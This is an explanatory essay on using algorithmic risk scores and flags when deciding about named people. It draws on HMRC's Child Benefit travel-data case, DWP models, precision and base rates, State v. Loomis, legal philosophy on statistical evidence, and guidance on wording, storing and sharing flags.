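# Appeals, audits and random sampling as safeguards when algorithms help decide about named people

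## From a score to a decision about a named person

Benefit agencies, tax offices, insurers, banks, employers and online platforms handle far more cases than their staff can examine. Many use an algorithm to pick out the cases most likely to involve fraud, error or another risk, and a member of staff then decides what to do about the person picked. The practice is spreading. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes US states spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that scan food-assistance applications for mistakes before payment.

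A score is a number or category that a model gives a person or case to estimate how likely something is. A flag is a mark on a case whose score has passed a set threshold or that a matching rule has picked out. A finding is a conclusion about what a particular person did or is. Someone with authority reaches it on evidence about that case, and it is open to challenge. An adverse decision leaves the person worse off, such as a refusal, a penalty, a suspension or a demand for repayment.

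### The decision chain

An algorithm turns data about a person into a score, and if the score crosses a threshold, the case is flagged for a reviewer. If the reviewer decides against the person, the decision is recorded and the person may appeal. An early mistake carries through the later steps until somebody catches it.

In *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the National Audit Office reconstructed one such chain in detail. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, broadly to people who live in the UK. In 2025 it looked for claimants who had moved abroad without telling it. A parent in Belfast might fly to Spain for a week and come home through Dublin and across the land border.

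The data came from the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, which compared claimants' details with the passenger information that carriers submit before travel. That information shows who intends to travel, so a person who cancels at the last minute still appears to have left. The first rollout also used only flight data, so it missed returns by ferry, by train or over the Irish border. The Belfast parent therefore has a recorded departure but no recorded return. Some travel records were wrong or attached to the wrong person. Matching errors also occur in other fields. The Texas Tribune found at least 87 voters across 29 counties whom SAVE, a US federal system for checking citizenship, had wrongly flagged as noncitizens.

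HMRC's matching rule gave a yes or a no, whereas a statistical model gives a number. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the UK benefits department, runs such a model on new Universal Credit claimants' requests for early payments, called advances. According to the official record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model outputs the probability that an advance is fraudulent and was trained on the outcomes of past requests.

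Past outcomes are risky to learn from because they record what earlier staff and systems suspected, which may differ from what was true. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) could measure the difference because it used a simulated food-delivery platform where the researchers knew which couriers stole orders. In the first half of the simulated year, the platform's risk engine warned 659 couriers and deactivated 203 of them, 199 of whom were thieves. But 254 of the 456 it warned but did not deactivate were also thieves. The researchers then asked AI models to find the thieves in a later queue of 308 warned couriers. The prompt steered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra towards the engine's past decisions. The model took them as correct and built classifiers that matched them closely, scoring 0.932 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Despite the classifiers' high scores,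 it caught none of the 78 thieves it was looking for. Given a shorter prompt that did not recommend the past decisions, and that differed in other ways too, the same model checked physical delivery evidence and caught 40 thieves without banning any innocent couriers.

*From Prediction to Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles* (2026), on US medical billing, notes that its confirmed fraud labels are rare, late and shaped by how much enforcement the authorities can afford. Real organisations seldom have better labels to learn from.

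The money-laundering labels in *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026) came from an insurer's own conclusions after limited investigation. The customers never heard about this, and the authorities gave no systematic feedback.

Someone also has to choose the threshold. The Home Office flagged to HMRC every claimant whose travel data suggested an absence of 12 weeks or more. In the 2024 pilot it searched the previous 12 months, but in the first rollout it searched the previous five years. HMRC had not planned the change and noticed it only after the rollout began, because the share of records that matched stayed about the same. The longer window made HMRC more likely to question claims for children born after the parent's supposed absence.

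Staff can remove a flagged case before it goes any further. During the pilot, experienced staff looked for signs of continuing UK employment in the payroll tax system and removed 12% of the matches before contacting anyone. HMRC then had to use temporary staff for the rollout, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. As a result, a Belfast parent with a local job, whom the early check would probably have removed in 2024, stayed in the process in 2025.

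HMRC staff opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment at the start of each, before seeing any evidence from the claimant. The letter about the suspension also asked for proof of residence within a month, and the version for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area had more than 70 questions over 14 pages. Claimants who did not reply lost the benefit, so a letter that went missing could have the same effect as a proven move abroad. Texas officials similarly directed clerks to demand proof of citizenship from flagged voters and to remove those who did not respond. Reviewers can also fail less visibly, by approving whatever the system proposes.

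People can later check only what was recorded. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how many claimants had received the long form, or how long it took on average to restore a payment. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026), drawing on the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, lists thin or missing records among the ways automation weakens review by the courts.

Child Benefit claimants could ask HMRC to reconsider and then appeal. By April 2026, HMRC had reopened 507 cases it had first assessed as ineligible, after claimants asked for reconsideration. But people can only contest a score if they know about it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes Dutch welfare scoring in which citizens did not know that an algorithm was scoring them and could not see their scores.

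Of the 23,794 claimants, HMRC eventually confirmed 9,010 (38%) as ineligible. Another 14,156 (59%) either proved eligible or left the process through the employment check, which HMRC had hastily brought back. A few of these may have been ineligible, since HMRC had begun to accept confirmation by telephone without documents. Even allowing generously for that, HMRC had stopped payments to thousands of people who were entitled to them.

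### Automated decisions and decision support

In a fully automated system, no person examines the case before the adverse decision. Michigan's unemployment agency ran such a system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), between 2013 and 2015. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that MiDAS sent tens of thousands of residents automated notices accusing them of wrongly taking benefits, and that more than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy. The state finalised a $20 million settlement in 2024. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) dates the reversal by courts and legislators to 2017–2024.

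Companies also make such decisions about people. The National Law Review reports that, after complaints from 171 people, a European data protection authority fined an online platform for deactivating accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings without any human assessment. The company can still appeal.

In decision support, an algorithm flags a case and a member of staff makes the decision. When DWP's model rates a request for an advance as high risk, an employee reviews the request and approves or declines it, and the claimant has the usual right of appeal. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end eligibility.

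The assurance that a person makes the decision is the best reason to want safeguards around decision support, because human involvement doesn't always prevent wrongful decisions. People took every decision in the Child Benefit case, yet most of those they acted against turned out to be eligible or to have evidence of UK work. The matching rule had already determined who would have to prove their innocence. Reviewers can correct mistakes only in the cases sent to them, often have no information beyond the data that produced the flag, and don't see the errors the system missed.

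The burden of a review varies a great deal. Advances that DWP's model flags and staff then approve reach the claimant a median of only one day later than those approved automatically. Reviews of whole Universal Credit claims are more intrusive, and only 21% of them identify a payment error, according to Administrative Fairness Lab research cited in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The department replies that these reviews have saved £1.7 billion.

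It is also not always obvious which kind of system is in use. *The right to human decision* notes that the line between a human decision and an AI decision can be unclear, and under EU data protection law a merely nominal review is unlikely to count. Official statements need careful reading for the same reason. In October 2026 a minister said in a parliamentary answer that DWP does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Yet the department is testing a model that selects claims for review. Both statements can be true because a review is not a fraud investigation, but a count of investigations alone would leave out everyone the model had selected for review.

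### Precision, recall and lift

Suppose an agency has 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are wrong. Its model flags 5,000 claims, and 300 of those are wrong.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 4,700 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,700 | 93,300 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all claims that are wrong (2,000 out of 100,000, or 2%). A false positive is a flagged claim with nothing wrong in it (4,700 claims). Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong (300 out of 5,000, or 6%). Lift is precision divided by the base rate, which is 3 here. A random draw of 5,000 claims would contain about 100 wrong ones, and the model's 5,000 contain three times as many. Recall is the share of all wrong claims that the model flags (300 out of 2,000, or 15%), and the model misses the other 1,700.

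Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The model classifies 93.6% of claims correctly, but an agency that flagged no claims would classify 98% correctly.

Improving either precision or recall usually worsens the other. If the agency lowered its threshold until it flagged all 100,000 claims, recall would reach 100%, but precision would fall to the base rate of 2% and lift would be 1. The simulated courier platform had high precision and low recall. Its engine was right about 98% of the couriers it deactivated but caught only 44% of the thieves it had warned. In child protection, a missed case may be the more serious error. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which reports an audit of a Latin American risk model, found a recall of 73%, meaning that the model had scored roughly one in four of the children who were separated as not at risk. It recommended giving caseworkers that detection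 rate so they would understand what the model misses.

A published figure can mislead readers who do not know what went into it. DWP says its advances model is around three times better than a random control group, which is a lift of about 3. That would mean a precision of 6% if the base rate were 2%, or 60% if it were 20%. The denominator also matters. HMRC's pilot found 2,245 ineligible claimants, who made up 61% of the enquiries it opened but 54% of the matches it investigated, because the employment check removed some matches before HMRC opened enquiries.

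All the numbers in the example are known because it is invented. An agency that investigates only the claims it flags can calculate its precision but not its base rate, recall or lift, which depend on claims that nobody examined. This problem is called selective labels. It is common in insurance, where, according to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), companies often investigate all of the highest-scoring claims and none of the lowest-scoring ones.

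### Three meanings of "audit"

Tax officials call the examination of one taxpayer's return an "audit". A random check is an examination of a person or claim chosen by lot, whatever the score, so an audit is a random check when the taxpayer is chosen at random. DWP does this with its control group, sending staff some requests for advances that were picked at random rather than by the model. Random checks show how often claims are wrong among people the system would never have flagged.

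In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), an audit is closer to a random re-examination, a fresh look at a finished decision chosen by lot, whether or not anyone appealed. Staff examine a random share of the events that a system would otherwise approve or block by itself. Each audit uses review capacity immediately, but the evidence it yields may arrive much later. Appeals also reopen decisions, but the affected person starts them and may supply facts that no one else has.

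A system audit is an examination of the whole system by people who do not run it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent study of a public employment agency, is a system audit based on five years of real decisions. The National Audit Office's work on Child Benefit is another, and it did not look at individual claims. An outside audit can expose a design fault, such as the missing employment check, that a reviewer working through one file at a time could easily mistake for bad luck.

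## Why a score is not a finding about the person scored

In the invented agency's 5,000 cases, the flags are three times better than chance but still wrong for 94 of every 100 people flagged. The agency has a good reason to check those claims first, but no reason yet to believe that any particular claimant was overpaid, because the odds are still about 16 to 1 against. A more accurate model would wrongly flag a smaller share of people, but it would still be wrong about some of them.

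### From a group to one person

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a flagged claim is wrong equal the odds before the flag multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the model flags wrong claims divided by the rate at which it flags correct ones. In the example, the odds start at 2 to 98. The model flags 15% of the wrong claims and 4.8% of the correct ones, a ratio of about 3.1, so a flag raises the odds to about 6 to 94.

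The starting odds describe the pool of claims, not the claimant. If the agency used the same model on another benefit where 20% of claims were wrong, and the model flagged wrong and correct claims at the same rates as before, 44% of its flags would be right. A person with identical data would get the same flag on both benefits, but it would be 6% likely to be right on the first and 44% on the second because of how other people had behaved.

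A person's score depends on which facts the model uses, even if the model is calibrated. A model is calibrated if its scores match what happens across many cases, so that about 10% of the claims it scores at 10% turn out to be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong. A model that scores every claim at 10% is perfectly calibrated. So is a model that gives 30% to the 200 claimants who have recently changed address (60 of their claims are wrong) and 5% to the 800 who have not (40 are wrong). Someone who has just moved scores 10% on the first model and 30% on the second, although both models are calibrated and the claim is the same. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem, because a person belongs to many groups and each group has its own rate.

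Often the model predicts a recorded outcome, such as "was sanctioned before", as a proxy for the conduct itself. Suppose 10% of claims are wrong in each of two districts, but staff check half the claims in one district and a fifth in the other, and sanction everyone they catch. Then 5% of claimants in the heavily checked district have a sanction on file, against 2% in the other. A model that predicts sanctions accurately will score people in the heavily checked district two and a half times as high, although they are no more likely to have done anything wrong.

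Even with perfect labels, evidence about a kind of conduct would not establish that a person committed a particular act. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, discuss *United States v. Vue*, a drug case against two Hmong brothers in Minneapolis. Police data showed that 95% of the city's smuggling cases involved people of Hmong ancestry, who made up 6% of the population. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 15. If a package of drugs sent to the brothers' address had already put their chance of guilt at 50%, their ancestry would apparently raise it to about 93%.

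Di Bello and his co-authors reject that last step. The 95% applies to smuggling in general, but a trial concerns one act at a particular time and place. Different versions of a crime can have very different offenders. Daytime burglaries of wealthy homes by skilled lock-pickers, for example, may involve quite different people from burglaries as a whole. Nobody knows how often the people who commit this specific kind of act fit the profile, so the likelihood ratio is also unknown. They compare the profile evidence to an eyewitness identification where the witness's distance and the lighting are unknown.

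Di Bello and colleagues argue that using the general figure for want of a better one, as a person forced to bet would, assumes the crime is a typical one, which nobody has shown. That seems right for a trial, but it applies less neatly to benefit flags, because some of them rest on facts about the case. HMRC's record of a departure with no return was evidence about a particular parent's trip, though weak. A score built from age, postcode and past sanctions is a profile. Many models mix the two, so an agency that wants to use an output as evidence has to identify and check the facts behind it.

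### What a finding needs

Someone also has to decide how much proof is enough. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more probable than not, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The legal scholar Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, links the criminal standard to how bad each kind of mistake is. If convicting an innocent person is 19 times as regrettable as acquitting a guilty one, a court should demand 95% certainty, because a 5% chance of the worse mistake, multiplied by 19, equals a 95% chance of the other. By the same reasoning, stopping payments solely because of a flag with 6% precision would make sense only if the agency thought a missed overpayment was almost 16 times as bad as a wrongly stopped payment.

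A hearing brings in facts that are missing from the data. For example, a parent in Belfast can describe a journey home through Dublin that the Home Office doesn't know about.

Finally, someone must take responsibility for the conclusion. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, the philosopher Thomson (1986) compares jurors with a spectator who says, on leaving the courtroom, that the defendant is guilty. The spectator has expressed an opinion, but when the jurors say the same thing, other officials punish the defendant because of it, so the jurors need grounds that justify imposing the punishment. An official who adopts a score as a conclusion also needs grounds that justify acting on it, and "the model rated you as high risk" is not sufficient.

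### State v. Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court applied these distinctions to criminal sentencing in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending on scales of one to ten. Loomis scored as high risk on all three scales (pretrial, general and violent).

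The same report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The trial judge still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision.

Loomis argued that his sentence violated due process. He could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe, the developer, treated the formula as a trade secret. He also argued that he had a right to an individual sentence rather than one based on group data, and that the tool improperly took gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments.

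Loomis based his objection to secrecy on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a plurality of the US Supreme Court found that a judge had violated due process by basing a death sentence partly on information that the defendant had no chance to deny or explain. The Wisconsin judges replied that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in his COMPAS report, one of which put his previous arrests at 12, and could argue that the scores were wrong. This answers only part of his objection, because he could correct the number of arrests but had no way to show that the formula gave arrests too much weight.

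The court accepted much of the defendant's argument about group data. Northpointe's own guide describes risk assessment as predicting the behaviour of groups. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision would score medium or high risk for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence. The department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases.

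The court concluded that a judge may consider a score if it does not determine the outcome and if other factors independently support the sentence. Judges may use it to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. These rules are hard to apply together, because when a judge spares one offender prison for a low score, a similar offender with a high score still goes to prison.

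Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also carry five written warnings:

- The developer has kept secret how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- Scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and it needs constant monitoring.
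- The tool was meant for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

In separate opinions, Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that a court may "consider" a score but may not "rely" on it, while Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. Abrahamson also complained that the court had struggled to understand COMPAS after refusing a brief from Northpointe. The distinction between considering and relying is hard to enforce. The trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without the scores, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this, but a judge who has seen a score cannot easily know what he would have done without it.

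An unsigned *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, also titled *State v. Loomis*, argued that the warnings would do little. They do not convey how strong the criticisms are. The warning about minority offenders, for example, mentions "questions", whereas the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white ones, a result Northpointe disputes. Judges also cannot adjust for a formula they cannot see, and people find it hard to defy an algorithm's recommendation or to ignore a number once they have it in mind. The comment supports this last point with general research about bias rather than tests of judges who had read the warnings, so it gives good reason to doubt the warnings but does not measure their effect. It prefers stricter remedies, such as excluding tools whose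 methods are secret.

### Guesses and facts in data protection law

UK data protection law makes a similar distinction for records. Its accuracy principle requires organisations to keep personal data correct and, where necessary, up to date. *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023), published by the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), separates this duty from statistical accuracy, which is how often a system gives the right answer.

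A score attached to a named person is personal data, so the accuracy principle covers it. The principle does not require a model to be right about everyone, which no model is. Accuracy depends on how the organisation records the output. A file that says a claimant committed fraud is inaccurate if she did not, but a file that says a model estimated, on a certain date, a 6% chance of an error is accurate whatever the truth about her claim. The ICO therefore advises organisations to record such outputs as "statistically informed guesses rather than facts".

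The guidance is not a statutory code, and an organisation that ignores its good-practice advice faces no penalty if it complies with the law another way. Labelling a score as an estimate can also make it harder to correct. If a claimant asks the agency to correct a wrong score, the agency may reply that the record is accurate because the model did produce that estimate. She needs a way to contest the use of the score as well as the wording of the file.

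### The puzzle of bare statistics

The argument is easy with a 6% flag, but it is harder to say whether a score could ever be accurate enough to serve as a finding by itself. Philosophers of law have explored this question through invented cases, the best known of which is in Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). At a rodeo, 499 people have paid for admission, but 1,000 are in the seats. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify whether a certain spectator paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that he did not pay is 0.501, which seems to meet the civil standard of proof. Cohen thought it would be plainly unjust for him to lose if the organisers sued. They could then win against every other spectator too, and collect 1,000 admission fees after admitting that 499 people had paid. He concluded that courts should compare the strength of each side's case rather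 than divide a fixed sum of probability between them.

Thomson made the puzzle harder by raising the odds. In her version, Tice and Simonson each want Summers dead. Acting independently, they fire at him at the same moment, Tice with 95 pellets and Simonson with five. One pellet kills him, and nobody can tell whose it was. The probability that it was Tice's is 95%, yet convicting Tice of murder on that basis seems wrong.

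Thomson's explanation is that the evidence lacks a suitable causal link to the fact in dispute. Suppose a weaving taxi causes a crash, and six in ten of the cabs in town belong to the Red Cab company. If a witness testifies that the taxi looked red, the taxi's colour would explain the testimony, whereas the company's share of the town's cabs has no such connection with the crash. A jury that convicts on numbers alone has good reason to believe its verdict, but would be right only by luck. Thomson has considerable sympathy with the view that punishing people on those terms is unjust, though she does not claim to have proved it. She does not object to statistics as such. Figures showing that an employer's workforce differs sharply from the local population can point to an intention to discriminate, which would also explain why the employer rejected a particular applicant.

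In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) compare two cases with equal probabilities. In one, a witness who is 70% reliable identifies a bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts will accept the witness's testimony but typically not the market share. They argue that the difference is sensitivity. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but the market share would have been the same.

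Enoch, Spectre and Fisher do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their children, one that convicts only when it knows the accused is guilty and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They say choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge. They distrust bare statistics because of the incentives that convicting on them creates. If 98% of a crowd has gatecrashed and the courts convict on that figure, someone standing outside the gate gains nothing by buying a ticket. Michael Pardo argues instead that the law should look for safety, which roughly means that a belief could not easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*.

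The legal scholar Frederick Schauer takes the opposing view in *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft book chapter, arguing that all evidence is ultimately probabilistic. A blind passenger who recognises a bus by its sound is generalising from earlier sounds that turned out to be buses, and sight works in much the same way. Direct evidence can also be worse than statistics. A court would probably let a jury hear from a driver who, without her glasses, read the name on a bus through fog from 300 feet as it drove away, but refuse to let the jury consider a bus company's 80% market share.

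Schauer adds an example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In a town where 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a taxi was blue. Out of 100 taxis, the witness would correctly call 12 blue and wrongly call 17 green ones blue, so the taxi was probably green (59%). Schauer attributes part of the puzzle to legal judgments being all-or-nothing. A statistician could settle the rodeo case by charging every spectator about half the price of a ticket.

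Thomson had already considered the claim that all evidence is statistical. She replied that even if trust in a witness rests on statistics about witnesses, a court can still ask for evidence with a causal link to the event, and can be more or less sure that it has some. Schauer grants that some evidence is more particular than other evidence. They disagree about whether the difference is worth any loss of accuracy.

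### A score with 95% precision

That disagreement is easy to see with a very good benefit model. Suppose it flags 1,000 claims, of which 950 are wrong and 50 are correct. If the agency acted on the flags alone, it would demand repayment from all 1,000 people while admitting that 50 of them owe nothing. This is the same problem as in Cohen's rodeo, though with a smaller share of people who owe nothing. Each claimant is in Tice's position, except that Tice had acted wrongfully and a claimant may have done nothing wrong.

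Whether a score is sensitive to the truth about a person depends on what went into it. If the model used age, postcode and past sanctions, an honest claimant with the same details would have scored just as high, and so has little to gain from honesty. A payroll record that contradicts the claim is sensitive, because it would probably not exist if the claim were correct. Enoch and colleagues tentatively treat DNA evidence as sensitive too, even though it comes with statistics, because investigators would probably not have found the match if the suspect were innocent. Two models with the same precision can therefore differ greatly as sources of evidence.

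Schauer's side has a serious reply, which is that reviewing each case can produce more mistakes than trusting the flags. Suppose reviewers who examine the evidence in each of 1,000 flagged claims are right 90% of the time, whether the claim is wrong or correct. If the agency acts only where a reviewer finds against the claimant, it will make 100 mistakes, compared with 50 if it had trusted the flags.

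But trusting the flags penalises 50 innocent claimants, while requiring a reviewer's finding penalises five and lets 95 wrong claims through. An agency should prefer the finding if it thinks that penalising an innocent claimant is more than about twice as bad as missing a wrong claim (95 wrong claims missed divided by 45 innocent claimants spared). That is a much weaker assumption than Shaviro's 19. The case for a finding therefore doesn't depend on Thomson's view of luck, but it does require reviewers to judge each case for themselves, because a reviewer who tends to agree with the flag will clear fewer of the 50.

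A model with an average precision of 95% can also work badly for some groups of people. If 100 of the 1,000 flagged claimants work across a border, and 40 of those 100 have correct claims, precision is 60% for them and almost 99% for the other 900. A claimant who can explain that she works across the border gives the agency information that the average leaves out.

### What a score can justify

Officials can choose whom to look at without claiming anything about what those people did. Enoch and colleagues suggest that using statistics raises no suspicion at all in some decisions about allocating resources, and Di Bello and colleagues observe that profiles meet less resistance when a judge is assessing general risk before a trial. A score can justify looking at a case, as long as the scrutiny is proportionate to the score's precision.

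Precision determines how much of the burden falls on people with nothing wrong in their claims. The table assumes each check takes a claimant two hours.

| Precision | Correct claimants checked for every 100 wrong claims found | Hours those claimants lose |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1,567 | 3,133 |
| 20% | 400 | 800 |
| 60% | 67 | 133 |
| 95% | 5 | 11 |

At 6%, an agency can reasonably compare the claim with payroll records it already holds, which takes none of the claimant's time, but it would struggle to justify 14 pages of questions. At 60%, it has good grounds to ask for documents. Repetition also matters, because someone whose score rests on fixed traits may face the same check every year, even if earlier checks found nothing.

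However precise a score is, it can justify only a check, not a penalty. Suspending a benefit while staff investigate is already an adverse decision, so it needs evidence about the case. An exception is reasonable for losses that nobody can reverse. A bank that suspects a transfer is going to a fraudster cannot hold a hearing before the money leaves, but it can delay the payment for a few hours and release it unless someone finds evidence in that time. The delay does little harm if the suspicion is wrong.

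## How a flag should be worded, stored and shared

A score that justifies only a check often reaches people who don't know its limits. The invented agency's data team knows that 94 of every 100 flags are wrong, but a reviewer sees only a line on a screen, and a colleague who opens the file two years later may notice only the word "fraud". Whether people keep treating a flag as just a reason to check a claim depends largely on how the agency words it, where it is stored and who can read it.

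### Two versions of one notice

Suppose the agency's model flags a claim for help with rent by a tenant called Dana Reed. A careless notice to the reviewer might read:

> FRAUD DETECTED. Dana Reed. Risk score 87/100 (HIGH). Suspend payment and recover overpaid benefit.

A better notice about the same claim would be longer:

> The model picked claim 40718 for review because the rent on it rose from £600 to £840 a month in February and the file holds no new tenancy agreement. Staff checks from January to March 2026 found errors in about 6 of every 100 claims the model picked. Version 4 of the model ran on 6 April, using claim data of 2 April 2026. Reviewers should look for the agreement in documents we already hold before asking the claimant for it. This notice is not evidence of an error and does not justify any change to payments. It expires on 6 July 2026. It is for the review team only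 and must not be copied to the main file or passed on.

The first change is to replace "detected" with "selected for review". "Detected" means that someone has found something out, and "fraud" adds that the claimant meant to do it. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on ARACHNE* (2025), about a tool that scores risks in EU spending, defines fraud as a deliberate irregularity that amounts to a criminal offence. The agency uses its model to find wrong claims, many of which may be honest mistakes, and the model has no information about intent. "Selected for review" describes what the agency did, so it stays true whatever the reviewer finds. The better notice also identifies a claim rather than a person, because the claim is what needs checking.

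The notice also omits the score. Many readers would take 87/100 to mean an 87% chance of fraud, when the chance of any error at all is about 6%. "High" is no clearer, since one reviewer may take it to mean more likely than not and another merely above average. The agency can use the score to order its queue without printing it on the notice. The 6% figure is an average, which can hide real differences between flags. If staff have checked enough cases, the agency can give separate rates, such as 14 in 100 for the highest-scoring fifth of flags and 4 in 100 for the rest.

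A flag that states its reason gives the reviewer something to check other than the claimant's character. If the reason is a question about rent, for example, one document could settle it. An internal notice can give detailed reasons with little risk of teaching people how to avoid detection, which agencies often worry about.

The dates matter because a flag can go out of date before anyone reads it. If Reed's landlord sent the new agreement on 4 April, the model could not have taken it into account on 6 April, because it was using data from 2 April. The Commission's tool, Arachne, recalculates its scores every week. Molemans (2016), in *Arachne FAQ*, explains that a score can change when the outside databases are refreshed or new data arrives from another country, even if the project has not changed. The version then in use also kept no history, so an official who had acted on a score in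 March could not look it up in June, though the next version was due to fix this. To be able to explain its decisions, an agency has to save each flag as the reviewer saw it.

Finally, the better notice has the reviewer start with the check that places no burden on the claimant, whereas the careless one requires a penalty before anyone has looked at the claim.

### Where a flag is kept and who can see it

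Arachne has unusually detailed rules on this. National authorities that manage EU funds use it to identify risky projects, contracts and companies. It combines their own records with commercial databases of company finances and ownership, sanctions lists, politically exposed people and unfavourable press coverage. It shows each indicator as a number and a coloured light, from green to red. The European Commission's *Guidance Note on the Use of Arachne* (2022), which its staff wrote and the Commission has not formally endorsed, says the results are not proof of error, irregularity or fraud. Authorities may not exclude anyone automatically, and they may sign a contract despite a red light.

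Under the European Commission's *Arachne Charter* for the 2014–2020 funding period, the scores are internal data that neither the Commission nor national authorities should publish. Staff may use them only for checking spending. Local administrators give access to named users, review the accounts periodically and close those of people who leave. Even the EU's anti-fraud office and its Court of Auditors have to justify each request. The FAQ adds that users must not print the information or spread it outside the control system, and that suspected fraud should go to investigators through the established reporting channel.

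Arachne+ replaced the old system between April and June 2026. The European Commission's *What is ARACHNE?* repeats that the tool makes no automatic decisions but does not mention the charter's ban on publication.

Confidentiality can also keep people from learning how they were scored. The charter requires authorities to tell recipients of EU money that the tool will process their data, but not to tell them their scores. A company with a red light for sharing its address with many others may have an innocent explanation, such as renting a desk in a business centre, but never learn that it needs to give one. According to the FAQ, a company can correct wrong information about itself only through its national company register, which it is unlikely to do if it doesn't know that the entry is causing a problem. Officials can request a correction when the system has matched the wrong records, but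 they have to notice the mistake first. Confidentiality should therefore protect people from outsiders' suspicion while still letting them see what the authority holds about them.

Flags should be kept apart from the main file because many staff who know nothing about the model will read that file over the years, and to them "flagged 2026, no error found" may still look like a warning. If Reed's reviewer finds an error, the finding and its evidence belong on the main file. Otherwise, the main file needs no entry. A separate log should record that the reviewer cleared the rent increase, so that the model does not pick it again next year. Under the charter, authorities should similarly record their decision when they choose not to check a high-scoring project.

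Expiry is harder to get right, because auditors may need old flags to find out whom a faulty model harmed. Arachne keeps its results for three years after the year in which the Commission approves a programme's accounts, which can be long after a flag has served its purpose. Flags would work better with two expiry dates. After three months, reviewers would no longer see an unresolved flag, and the agency could no longer use it against the claimant. A copy would stay in the locked log for auditors until a later, fixed deletion date. The agency should also keep unresolved flags out of the model's training data, because they would train the model to flag the same people again.

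A vague record can leave even a cleared person unable to find out what went wrong. Minnesota Lawyer's *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (2023) describes Kylese Perryman, whom police detained for five days at the age of 19 over a 2021 carjacking and a series of robberies. His lawyers said work time sheets and phone data placed him elsewhere. After police dropped the charges, expunging his record took several more months. His lawsuit could not establish whether the mistake was made by analysts using facial recognition software or by a detective comparing photographs, and the authorities gave conflicting accounts. A line in the record stating who made the match, when and with what tool would probably have answered the question.

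### When a lead becomes an accusation

The Angela Lipps case shows how people can come to trust a weak lead more as it passes from one office to another. In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks in the Fargo area of North Dakota. According to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake card through Clearview AI's facial recognition software. It returned a social media picture of Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee.

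The first thing to check was which photograph had been searched, because the face on a fake card may not belong to the person using it, as Fargo's then police chief, Dave Zibolski, later explained. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports that Zibolski also said Fargo's detectives had "assumed wrongly" that the search included surveillance photographs of the thief. A note on the lead identifying the picture the investigator had searched would have exposed both problems. According to Lipps's lawsuit, a West Fargo investigator had considered the same lead and declined to seek a warrant.

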